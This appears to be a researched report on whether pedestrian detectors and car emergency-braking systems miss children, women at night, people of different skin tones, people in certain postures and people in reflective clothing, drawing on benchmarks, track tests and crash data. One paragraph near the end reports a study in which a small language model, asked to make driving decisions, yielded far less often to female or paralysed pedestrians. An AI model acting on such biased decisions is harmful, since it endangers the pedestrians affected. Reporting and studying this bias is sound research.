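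CSP has the smallest gap between its miss rates for children and adults, at 12.7 points, but it misses half of the children. Cascade R-CNN misses about a quarter of them, and its ratio of child to adult miss rates is high mainly because it misses so few adults. Similarly, the most accurate method in Brandão's study missed children 1.83 times as often as adults, yet it still found more children than the next-best method. An engineer who picked a detector for its small gap could therefore put more children in danger. The overall miss rate hardly reflects children, because they made up only 3% of the people Li and colleagues labelled. Cascade R-CNN misses about 5.8% of all people, compared with 5.1% of adults.

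Part of the gap probably comes from size. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a person at a height of

pixels = 1,000 × height / distance

An adult 1.75 metres tall fills 44 pixels from head to foot at 40 metres, while a child 1.15 metres tall has to be 26.3 metres away to fill as many. Li and colleagues found that the boxes around children and around missed people both tended to be small. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) report similar evidence in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*. They placed one type of pedestrian at a time in CARLA, a driving simulator. The detector did worse on children, but when they grouped the pedestrians by box area, its confidence was no lower for children in the group with the largest boxes.

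Size may not explain the whole gap. Brandão notes that children are rare in street pictures, partly because they are at school during working hours, so detectors have fewer examples to learn from. Children also run, play and bend down more than adults. None of the three studies compared real children with real adults of the same pixel height, so they don't show how much of the gap remains after controlling for size.

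The gap would still matter for safety even if size explained all of it. If the car in the earlier example had a detector that recognised every figure at least 44 pixels tall, whatever its age, it would detect the adult at 40 metres and the child at 26.3 metres. The car needs 28.2 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so it would stop almost 12 metres short of the adult. It would detect the child about 2 metres too late and hit the child at roughly 18 km/h.

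Comparing only figures of equal pixel height would show no gap in this example, because each child would be paired with an adult one and a half times as far away. This comparison helps to find the cause. If the cause is size, the car needs a sharper camera or a lower speed, but if it is a shortage of examples, the detector needs more pictures of children. A minimum stopping distance is in metres, however, so a test of the safety constraint should compare a child and an adult at the same distance.

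The usual minimum of 50 pixels probably makes the gap look smaller than it is at equal distance. With the camera described above, the adult meets that minimum up to 35 metres away and the child only up to 23. Between those distances, the test counts missed adults but not missed children.

### Skin tone and a figure that changed

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used BDD100K to test whether detectors do worse on pedestrians with darker skin. They divided people by the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of how easily skin burns, into a lighter group (types 1 to 3) and a darker group (types 4 to 6). They first planned to label everyone, but even a single annotator labeled the same picture differently on different occasions, so they kept only boxes with an area of at least 10,000 pixels, roughly 150 pixels tall for a standing figure.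 This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the part of BDD100K they used for testing.

The result depends on the overlap limit. With a limit of 0.75, the average precision of eight detectors was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. With the usual limit of 0.5, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors apparently found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box can also be dangerous, for example if the software uses the box's lower edge to estimate the person's distance. But the person has still been detected, and a larger margin can absorb the error in position.

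Wilson and colleagues looked for explanations of the gap at the strict limit. The gap remained when they excluded partly hidden people (74.6% against 62.1%). They also retrained a detector so that errors on darker-skinned people counted three times as much. Precision rose for both groups, but the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. At night the detector did better on darker-skinned people, though there were only 15 of them.

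The small sample also limits the main result. The researchers calculated that an estimate based on 100 people can be off by 17 points, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight detectors showed the strict gap, but they were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

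Four years later, Li and colleagues called the first version of their paper *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. It reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians 7.52 points more often than lighter-skinned ones, and the press repeated the figure. Later versions give a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction, with miss rates of 30.15% for lighter skin and 29.71% for darker skin. Both versions list results for pictures taken without rain, and these show where the change comes from:

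| Detector | First version: lighter | First version: darker | Later version: lighter | Later version: darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 34.7% | 37.0% | 34.9% | 36.9% |
| CSP | 52.9% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| MGAN | 44.5% | 47.9% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
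| PRNet | 51.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, account for 99% of the change in the average gap. Their miss rates for darker-skinned people fell from about a third to less than 4%, while the other six detectors gave almost the same results as before. The pedestrians can hardly have changed, or the other six detectors' results would have changed too, so Li and colleagues must have run or scored these two differently. Miss rates for adults overall also fell for all four general detectors, so the team may have switched to stronger variants. But that would not explain why YOLOX originally missed darker-skinned people five times as often as lighter-skinned people when Faster R-CNN did not on the same pictures. An error in the first run or its scoring seems the most likely explanation, although the tables alone cannot prove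 it.

The revised average is close to zero partly because opposite differences cancel out. Across all pictures, the four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people 2.5 points more often, and the four specialised ones missed darker-skinned people 1.6 points more often. A particular detector may therefore still miss either group more often. The average results of the two studies are closer than their headline claims, since at an overlap of 0.5 the average difference was very small at most in both. The studies are not fully independent, because Li and colleagues used skin labels that Wilson's team had collected for the training pictures of BDD100K.

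Both also provide little evidence about pedestrians at the distance where a car has to start braking. With the example camera, a 1.75-metre adult who is 150 pixels tall is less than 12 metres away, and a car at 60 km/h needs more than twice that distance to stop. At 35 metres the same adult is 50 pixels tall, with a head about 7 pixels high. At night the visible skin may be a few dim pixels, and the detector has to rely mostly on clothing and outline. Annotators can't reliably judge skin tone at that size, so this method can't measure the gap at the distances where it would matter most.

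Pathiraja and colleagues tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of lighting. They tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on FACET, a set of 32,000 pictures in which annotators had rated people's skin tone on a ten-step scale. They averaged recall over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so their measure too penalises inaccurate boxes. Over the whole set, the detector did better on lighter skin, even when they artificially darkened the pictures. When they used 1,000 pictures for each skin tone, recall was still higher for lighter skin, but there was no clear difference in confidence. The gap between skin tones almost vanished in pictures that annotators had marked as dimly lit and was larger in well-lit ones. When they kept only pictures in which everyone had the same skin tone, recall was higher for darker skin.

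Choosing other pictures should not reverse the difference if skin tone itself caused it. Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on who appears together in a picture and how the detector's boxes are distributed among them. In the simulator, where they controlled the scene, skin tone made little difference, but they had only one pedestrian model for each tone. Their artificial darkness also lacked the noise and headlight glare of real night pictures, because they made it by multiplying all pixel values by the same factor.

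Some papers still cite the superseded or misread figures. Pathiraja and colleagues cite the first version of Li's paper for the claim that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues say Wilson's team found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. In Wilson's tables, 2.8 points is the gap for one detector over all hours, and that detector's gap was reversed at night. *ICON²* (2023), which proposes more reliable benchmarks of this kind, describes earlier work on driving scenes as only observing such gaps.

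### Darkness, low contrast, rain and fog

In daylight, the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed an average of 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women. At night, the averages rose to 33.2% for men and 36.6% for women. All eight missed women more often at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. YOLOX, for instance, missed 10.0% of men and 14.5% of women.

The cause is unknown. Women are shorter than men on average and so fill fewer pixels, which may matter more in poor light. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, which was absent in daylight. Clothing and people's positions relative to street lamps could also play a part, but Li and colleagues labelled neither.

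The average miss rate rose from 41.3% by day to 63.2% at night for children, and from 18.8% to 37.7% for adults. The gap between children and adults grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points, but the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.7 because the adult miss rate rose by a larger proportion. The night results are based on few children. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 71, of whom Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN each missed 24.

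Lower contrast also widened the gender gap, with the detectors missing women more often than men. Li and colleagues converted each picture to grey, measured how widely pixel brightness varied, and sorted the pictures into three levels of contrast. As contrast fell, the gap between children and adults also widened for the four general detectors. The skin-tone gap differed between detectors. At low contrast, CSP and PRNet had more trouble with darker-skinned people, and RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN with lighter-skinned ones. This measure of contrast describes the whole picture, so a picture with a bright sky can have high contrast overall even if a person in a dark coat is nearly invisible against a dark hedge.

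Rain made the detectors worse for everyone but hardly changed the gap between children and adults, which was 21.3 points in pictures without rain and 21.6 with it. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 20 children, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of rain on the gap. The datasets contained too few pictures of fog or snow for any comparison.

Pathiraja and colleagues varied the fog in a simulator and found that the largest difference in average recall between body sizes shrank from 9.5 points in clear air to 3.2 points at 75% fog, and was 5.0 points in the thickest fog. Recall fell for both groups, and when a detector finds hardly anyone, there is little room for a difference. Similarly, CSP's gap between children and adults shrank from 18.3 to 12.6 points at night, while its miss rate for children rose from 47% to 76%. A developer who reports only the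 gap could therefore present a serious deterioration as an improvement.

### Posture, viewing angle and hidden legs

Software can work out posture from marked body joints, whereas annotators have to guess age and skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a version of EuroCity Persons that marks 17 points on each person and records body orientation, which let them classify 194,909 pedestrians taller than 60 pixels. That is almost ten times as many people as Li and colleagues had labelled by age. They counted a person's legs as apart, roughly, if a knee was bent by more than 12 degrees or the legs were spread by more than 10 degrees. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested five specialised pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a general detector from 2025 that is the newest in any of these studies.

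At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average. Miss rates were 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart, and 4.9 points higher for straight arms than for bent ones. They were also 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the car, and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. This pattern is a concern for braking systems because a pedestrian crossing the road usually appears from the side, and one waiting at the kerb often stands with legs together.

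Hidden legs had a larger effect. The miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for a joint of the arm or shoulder and 4.7 for an eye, an ear or the nose. Khoshkdahan and colleagues give the example of people behind parked vehicles, where only the upper body shows. Children are likely to be affected most, because a car bonnet 1 metre high hides roughly 57% of a 1.75-metre adult standing right behind it and 87% of a 1.15-metre child.

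Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked whether size explained these gaps by repeating the analysis with only the people taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. No gap changed direction, and the averages for legs, arms and viewing angle moved by at most 1.4 points. Posture therefore has an effect apart from size. The researchers didn't label age, so we can't tell from this check whether the same holds for children.

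The confidence threshold changes all of these figures. YOLOv12-X, the larger version, missed 18.9% of people at a threshold of 0.25 and 51.3% at 0.75, and its gap between legs together and legs apart grew from 12.1 to 15.7 points. For F2DNet, a specialised detector, that gap grew from 2.9 to 10.8 points. Cascade R-CNN was much steadier. Its miss rate rose only from 5.6% to 10.8%, and its gap was still only 2.9 points at 0.75. A gap measured at one threshold may therefore not apply to a car that runs at another, and miss rates from different studies are hard to compare.

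Training on more pictures of pedestrians does not necessarily help everyone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the smaller YOLOv12 further on CityPersons and concluded that this reduced most of its gaps. The gaps for legs and arms did shrink, but at a threshold of 0.25, the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

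### People whom the benchmarks leave out

None of these five studies reports miss rates for wheelchair users, though Li and colleagues name disability as an attribute that future datasets should cover. Detectors may miss wheelchair users more often than standing adults, because a person in a wheelchair is lower and the chair can hide part of the legs, and both small size and hidden legs are associated with higher miss rates. But a wheelchair is also a large, distinctive object that a detector could learn to recognise. Only a test with enough wheelchair users would show which effect is stronger.

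Clothing is also missing, although it covers most of what a camera can see of a pedestrian. Pathiraja and colleagues examined which parts of an image DETR relied on and suspected that it uses the whole figure more than exposed skin. They then asked how clothing affects detection, but they had no data showing the same person in different clothes. The simulator had 50 ready-made pedestrians and no simple way to change them. In ordinary street images, clothing is correlated with season, weather, age and gender, so a dark winter coat often appears in poor light.

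The rules for selecting people exclude some of the hardest cases. Li and colleagues left out people who were small or substantially hidden, partly because annotators cannot judge their age or gender with confidence. Wilson and colleagues discarded anyone whose skin tone their annotators could not agree on. But distance, darkness or a parked car in the way can make a person hard to detect as well as hard to annotate. The published miss rates are therefore based on easier cases, and they may understate both the risk and the differences between groups.

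Labels for the remaining people are still judgements. The two annotators in Li's team agreed closely on age, with scores between 0.83 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but both could take a tall twelve-year-old for an adult. Random labelling mistakes tend to make a gap in miss rates look smaller. Suppose a detector misses 30% of children and 5% of adults, and one in five people labelled "child" is really a short adult. The measured miss rate for "children" would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%, and the gap would appear to be about 20 percentage points instead of 25.

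### From a picture to a car

All five studies tested research detectors on single camera pictures. Georgia Tech, where Wilson and colleagues worked, reported that much of the criticism of their study was about its not examining the models and training data that car makers use, which are not public. The same objection applies to the other four studies. Some of the detectors they tested would be unfit for any car. CSP missed more than 60% of the people with skin labels, who were among the largest in the pictures. A company with more data, better cameras and newer models probably misses far fewer people, but it may not miss children and adults equally often. Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer people than CSP, yet its ratio was much higher.

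Brandão notes that a car sees the same pedestrian in many frames as it approaches, and that many driverless cars carry lidar. Whether repeated frames narrow the gap depends on how strongly the misses are correlated across frames, which single images can't show. Radar and lidar emit their own signals and so work in the dark, which could reduce the gap between men and women at night. They are less certain to remove the gap for children, because a smaller body also reflects fewer laser pulses.

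These benchmarks can therefore show a developer which groups to test, but not the miss rate of a particular car. The case for testing children separately is strong, since both old and new methods missed them more often than adults, in several datasets and in simulation. Developers also have good reason to test detection of women at night and of people whose legs are hidden, though each of those results comes from a single study. For skin tone, the evidence supports checking each detector more than it supports a general claim in either direction.

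A driving system can detect a pedestrian and still treat that person worse than others. Some researchers now propose to let language models make driving decisions, and Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested whether such models yield equally to all pedestrians. They used an image-reading model to describe street pictures in which a pedestrian was about to cross, checked the descriptions by hand and kept 3,157 of them. They then varied only the description of that person. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of cases when the pedestrian's gender was not given, 61% when the pedestrian was female and only 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. GPT-4o, a much larger model, stopped almost every time, and most of its differences between groups were not significant. The tests used written scenes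 rather than actual driving, but every scene mentioned the pedestrian, so better detection recall would not have changed the decisions.

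## Track tests with real cars and dummies

On a test track, engineers can dress the same dummy in different clothes and measure how much a production car slows down for each outfit, which was not possible with the image benchmarks. In each of two recent nighttime experiments, some cars braked for a dummy in dark clothes but not for one in reflective clothing, which people wear so that drivers can see them better.

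### Four outfits at 25 mph

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, ran the first of these experiments. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports results for three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult-sized dummy crossed its path at a right angle.

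The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or the black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The reflective material was retroreflective, meaning it sends light back towards its source, so a driver sees it shine in the car's own headlights. The researchers left the crosswalk unlit, or lit it to 10 lux or to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The table shows how much of its speed each car lost on average, with low-beam headlights.

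| Car | Added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The Forester stopped in time in every run but one. In that run the dummy wore strips in 10 lux of light, and the car still slowed by 82%.

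The strips allow the clearest comparison, because the dummy wore the same black clothes underneath. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% and the CR-V by 39% for plain black clothes, but neither slowed once the researchers had added the strips. In the unlit tests on low beams, the CR-V did not slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show whether the strips affected its braking.

More light helped both cars when the dummy wore black, but not always when it wore white. With the dummy in white, the CR-V cut its speed by 95% at 10 lux but by only 62% at 20 lux. The CX-5 slowed slightly less for white as the light increased, and at 20 lux it slowed far less for white than for black. On the unlit road, with the dummy in black, high beams raised the CR-V's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the CX-5's from 30% to 68%. The researchers did not test high beams with the other outfits.

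Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the averages appear to come from very few runs. IIHS states that the Forester lost more than 80% of its speed in its only failed run, and the average for that combination of clothing and light is 82%. That average probably comes from the failed run alone, because the car stopped completely in the others, and including even one of them would mean the failed run's speed reduction was 64% or less. The CR-V's drop from 95% to 62% could likewise reflect one bad run. The result for the strips is more reliable, since neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at any of the three light levels.

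An average can also differ from the result of every individual run. An average speed reduction of 50% over two runs may mean that the car hit the dummy at half speed both times, or that it stopped once and did not brake at all the other time. The risk to a pedestrian is very different in these two cases.

Before this experiment, the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating and the Forester the top rating, "superior", in the institute's regular night-time tests. The dummies in those tests wear black shirts and blue trousers. The institute notes that car makers are already working on night-time braking in response to its ratings, so they may have tuned their systems most carefully for dummies in dark clothes. A good rating with one outfit does not guarantee that a car will brake as well for a pedestrian in another.

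### Six newer cars, with adults and children

ADAC, a German automobile club, published the second experiment in October 2026 as *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026) ("ADAC study shows dangerous safety gap in emergency braking assistants"). The six cars were a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra (Hesse 2026, *ADAC-Studie*). ADAC tested them in the dark, with scenarios based on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars.

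All six cars avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary warning vest. When the dummy wore standard reflective workwear instead, nearly all braked too late or not at all. All six also detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the CLA detected a child dummy in reflective clothing running into the road from behind a parked car. According to Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the test, the CLA responded adequately to every obstacle.

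According to the headline of WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026), braking assistants overlook many children. The failure appeared when the child dummy wore reflective clothing. All six cars detected the child in dark clothes and stopped for the adult in a reflective vest, so they would have passed if ADAC had tested only those two dummies. Developers who test children and reflective clothing separately could therefore miss this failure.

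The results don't show how much of the failure was due to the child's size, though. The child's reflective outfit differed from the adult's vest, and the adult in workwear caused similar failures. To separate the effects of size and clothing, a tester would have to dress adult and child dummies in matching clothes and have them cross in the same way.

ADAC's results also cannot be used to rank the cars, because ADAC determined a separate reference speed for each one. Suppose one car stops for the child dummy in dark clothes from 50 km/h and another only from 25 km/h, and each is then tested at its own speed with the dummy in reflective clothing. If the first car fails and the second passes, the second isn't necessarily safer, since it might also fail at 50 km/h. The test can show whether a change of clothes makes the same car perform worse. Separate speeds help with this, because testing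 every car at a speed low enough for all of them to pass might hide a weakness in the better ones.

ADAC's German test used standard workwear, and most of the cars still failed. This filled a gap in the American test, for which IIHS had copied the pattern of strips on road workers' clothing but put them on black cloth. The real garments are usually bright orange or yellow, and IIHS called for further research with the equipment that workers actually wear. The people at risk include road workers, police and rescue crews, who often stand in or beside moving traffic at night.

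### Visible to drivers, missed by cars

Reflective clothing lets human drivers see a person in the dark from much farther away. *Good visibility through the dark season*, a Familienportal.NRW page for parents that uses figures from the ADAC Foundation, reports that a person becomes visible at 25 metres in dark clothes, 40 metres in light ones and 140 metres in reflective ones. An attentive driver who takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared could stop in time from about 47 km/h if the person wears dark clothes, 64 km/h if they wear light ones and 136 km/h if they wear reflective ones. These figures are rough because visibility depends on the headlights, the road and the driver's eyes. The same assumptions give a stopping distance of about 28 metres at 50 km/h, which matches the full-braking distance in *Sichtbarkeit von Personen bei Dunkelheit*, an infographic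 from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Familienportal.NRW gives about 40 metres at that speed, which implies gentler braking.

The track tests show that a pedestrian who is easier for a driver to see isn't always easier for a detector to see. At 20 lux, the CX-5 braked most for the dummy in plain black, and not at all for the same black clothes with reflective strips. On the unlit road, it braked more for white than for black and most for the reflective jacket, in line with the human figures, but still not at all for the strips. A detector doesn't necessarily use the pattern that makes the strips work for drivers. IIHS explains that moving strips on the joints help drivers because people quickly recognise the pattern as a walking person.

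If developers choose test scenes by how easily they themselves can spot the pedestrian in night-time pictures, they will treat a road worker in reflective clothing as an easy case. They may then collect more pictures of people in dark coats and never discover that the detector misses the worker.

The effect of reflective clothing on detection depends on the car, the garment and the light, so the tests do not show that it generally makes detection worse. All six cars ADAC tested stopped for the adult in the vest. On the unlit road, the CX-5 slowed by 53% for the reflective jacket, compared with 30% for plain black.

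The Forester and the CLA show that cars already on sale can brake for people in these clothes, but the experiment did not establish what a car needs to do so. The Forester's system can measure the distance to an object by comparing images from its two forward cameras. This may make the car less dependent on recognising the object as a person, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Neither experiment showed whether the successful cars also brake more often when they don't need to. Their makers may have accepted this in order to detect more people. A fairer comparison would also test whether the cars that stop for the worker stop for reflective signs, posts and empty jackets.

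Pedestrians should keep wearing reflective clothing, according to ADAC's advice as Hesse and Auto24 report it. This is consistent with the results, because an emergency brake usually matters only if the driver fails to react:

P(collision) = P(driver fails) × P(brake fails, given that the driver fails)

Suppose drivers fail to react in time to 10% of pedestrians in dark clothes and 1% of those in reflective clothes. Suppose also that when the driver fails, the emergency brake fails for 30% of the pedestrians in dark clothes and all of those in reflective clothes. The chance of a collision is then 3% in dark clothes and 1% in reflective clothes, so reflective clothes are still safer. But if the driver is looking at a phone and would not notice anyone, the chances rise to 30% and 100%. This blind spot is tolerable mainly because reflective clothes alert drivers, and a driverless car with the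 same detector would not have that protection.

### Possible causes

A track test measures the whole chain from the sensors to the brakes. If a car doesn't slow down, an observer outside it can't tell whether its camera delivered a poor image, its detector registered nothing, or later software didn't trigger the brakes.

IIHS is unsure why the Honda and Mazda systems failed with the strips, though its researcher David Kidd says the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". Hesse reports that ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. According to Auto24, reflectors placed low on the body caused the trouble. That would fit the results for adults, since an ordinary vest has its reflectors on the torso. It might also help explain the results for children, because even a reflector on a small child's back is only about as high as an adult's hips.

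Glare could explain why the CR-V did not slow for a dummy in either reflective strips or a reflective jacket. Retroreflective cloth returns the headlights' beam towards the car, where it could overexpose the camera image and wash out the person's outline. Glare alone is a poor explanation for the CX-5, which slowed by 53% to 62% for the jacket but not at all for the strips. If glare were the cause, a whole jacket should interfere with detection at least as much as a few narrow strips.

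The detector may also have learned from too few pictures of people dressed like this. In the dark, reflective strips on black clothing appear as separate bright bars, which may look more like the reflectors on roadside posts and barriers than like a person. This would explain why the placement of the strips matters more than the amount of reflective material. The explanation is a conjecture, because nobody has published a comparison of these cars' training pictures with their track results.

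A third possibility is that the detector reported something but the braking logic rejected it. Roads have many reflective signs and posts, so to avoid false alarms a maker might require stronger evidence before the car brakes hard for a bright object. In that case, the perception system would have registered the person and the fault would lie in a design decision, as it partly did in the Tempe crash.

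A few more runs could help tell these explanations apart. If the car brakes for a dummy with strips only on the chest but not for one with strips only on the legs, placement is the problem. If dimmer headlights restore the braking, glare becomes a more likely cause. The manufacturers could settle much of the question by checking the cars' internal records, which would show whether the dummy ever appeared on the list of objects and how it was classified.

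ADAC expects that software updates could improve cars already on the road. This is plausible if the problem is classification or braking logic, but an update may not be enough if the camera cannot record the person's outline. For now, ADAC bases its suspicion on the behaviour of complete cars. The CLA's success shows that at least one combination of hardware and software works, but not that new software alone would fix the other five cars.

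### How speed changes the result

IIHS used a single speed, and ADAC did not test the same car at a series of increasing speeds, so neither experiment shows how braking success falls as a car approaches faster. An older test by the American Automobile Association (AAA), reported in *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), did compare speeds. It used four sedans from that model year: a Chevrolet Malibu, Honda Accord, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. At 20 mph in daylight, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs and hit a child dummy that ran out from between two parked cars in 89%. At 30 mph, the braking systems were ineffective in every scenario. At night, they were ineffective even with an adult dummy.

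Cars have improved since then. All six cars that ADAC tested detected a child in dark clothes at night, which would have been remarkable in 2019. How much they have improved is hard to judge because the tests used different scenarios and speeds.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs 2.25 times as much distance to brake to a stop from 30 mph as from 20 mph. How hard the car hits someone at a higher speed depends on whether distance or time limits its reaction.

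On a dark road the limit is often distance, because the headlights reach no further when the car drives faster. Suppose a car starts to brake at the last point from which it can still stop from 40 km/h. If it starts at the same point and brakes equally hard from a higher speed *v* in km/h, then

impact speed = √(*v*² − 40²)

When a pedestrian suddenly steps off the kerb, the limit is more often time. A faster car that would reach the person after the same number of seconds is further away when it starts to brake, so it has a little more room. If the time is just enough to stop from 40 km/h, then

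impact speed = √(*v*² − 40*v*)

| Approach speed | Impact speed, same distance | Impact speed, same time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 30 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 45 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 69 km/h | 57 km/h |

A car that barely stops in time from 40 km/h can hit a pedestrian at 30 km/h if it approaches at 50 km/h. This example doesn't predict how the Forester would perform, since it may have stopped with metres to spare.

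The test speed also affects how large the difference between two outfits appears. Suppose a car driving at 40 km/h barely stops in time for a dummy in one outfit but brakes later for a dummy in another, losing only 62% of its speed and hitting it at about 15 km/h. With the same distances available for braking, the car would stop for both outfits from 30 km/h, and from 80 km/h it would hit the dummies at 69 and 71 km/h. A test at either of those speeds would show little or no difference between the outfits, although the car brakes later for one of them at every speed.

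If the car never reacts to the dummy with the strips, it hits it at full speed even from 20 km/h. The results for the two outfits then differ at every speed from which the car can brake for the dummy in the other outfit. Slow runs are therefore a good way to distinguish late detection from no detection, which a single run at 40 km/h cannot always do. ADAC found both kinds of failure, and n-tv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) also describes reactions that came too late or not at all.

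A more informative test would start at a low speed, raise it in small steps until the car hits the dummy, and repeat this for each outfit, body size and level of light. This would give the highest speed from which the car reliably stops for each kind of pedestrian, which engineers could compare with the speeds the car is allowed to drive. If a car stopped for a child in dark clothes from 50 km/h, but for a child with a reflective school bag only from 20 km/h or less, a rule that lets it pass a school at 30 km/h would protect only the first child.

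## Crashes and defect investigations on public roads

On real roads, cars with pedestrian AEB hit fewer pedestrians than the same models without it, but the best-known US study found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. Researchers can detect this difference in crash records because the records cover many vehicles in ordinary use. But the records contain little about the pedestrian, so researchers cannot use them to test most of the differences that appeared in the benchmarks and on the track. Investigations of individual crashes can provide some of the missing detail, because investigators can sometimes obtain the car's logs and see what its detector reported.

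### The same models with and without the system

In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, an IIHS study, Cicchino (2022) examined cars from model years 2017 to 2020. She chose models on which pedestrian AEB was optional, to compare otherwise similar cars, and found 1,483 pedestrian crashes in police records from 18 states. Cars with the system had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, compared with 41.6 for cars without it.

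That is a gap of 42%, but AEB does not account for all of it. Nissans, for instance, had high crash rates with or without the system, and they made up 24% of the crashes without it but only 8% of those with it. When Cicchino adjusted for the car model, the driver's age and gender, the state, the year and the headlights, the gap shrank to 27%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 14% to 38%.

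Insured years don't show how much of a car's driving happens at night or on fast roads. For those comparisons Cicchino used a second method, quasi-induced exposure, which takes crashes that AEB should not affect as a stand-in for the amount and kind of driving. She chose crashes in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car. The result is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (*P*₁ / *R*₁) / (*P*₀ / *R*₀)

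*P*₁ and *R*₁ are the numbers of pedestrian crashes and rear impacts for cars with AEB, and *P*₀ and *R*₀ are the same counts for cars without it. If cars with AEB had 60 pedestrian crashes and 2,000 rear impacts, and cars without it had 100 and 2,500, the ratio would be 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75, a reduction of 25%. Cicchino's adjusted result was also 0.75, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.95. The method assumes that AEB does not change how often other drivers hit the car from behind. If sudden automatic braking caused 5% more rear impacts, a system that prevented no pedestrian crashes would appear to prevent about 5% of them.

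With this method she could separate the conditions:

| Condition | Change in odds of a pedestrian crash with AEB | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark without street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | −32% | −55% to +2% |
| 30–35 mph | −34% | −54% to −5% |
| 40–45 mph | −22% | −45% to +19% |
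| 50 mph or more | +32% | −30% to +150% |
| Car not turning | −34% | −49% to −13% |
| Car turning | +10% | −29% to +68% |

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) summarises the third row as "no difference" on unlit roads, but the figures are less definite. Only 11% of the 646 crashes in this analysis, about 70, happened on such roads, so the data are compatible with AEB preventing a quarter of such crashes or none. The evidence for a difference between daylight and unlit roads is stronger. If AEB worked equally well in both, chance would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. The differences between speed limits were not statistically significant.

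A system may show no benefit for reasons other than a missed detection. Owner's manuals often state that the system is not designed to activate at higher speeds, and Cicchino suggests that makers may also restrict it while the driver is turning. A lack of benefit in the dark points more directly to perception. When IIHS tested eight small SUVs on a dark track, performance generally fell, but a Volkswagen Taos that used only radar did as well as in daylight. It had also been the worst performer in daylight, so radar alone did not solve the problem.

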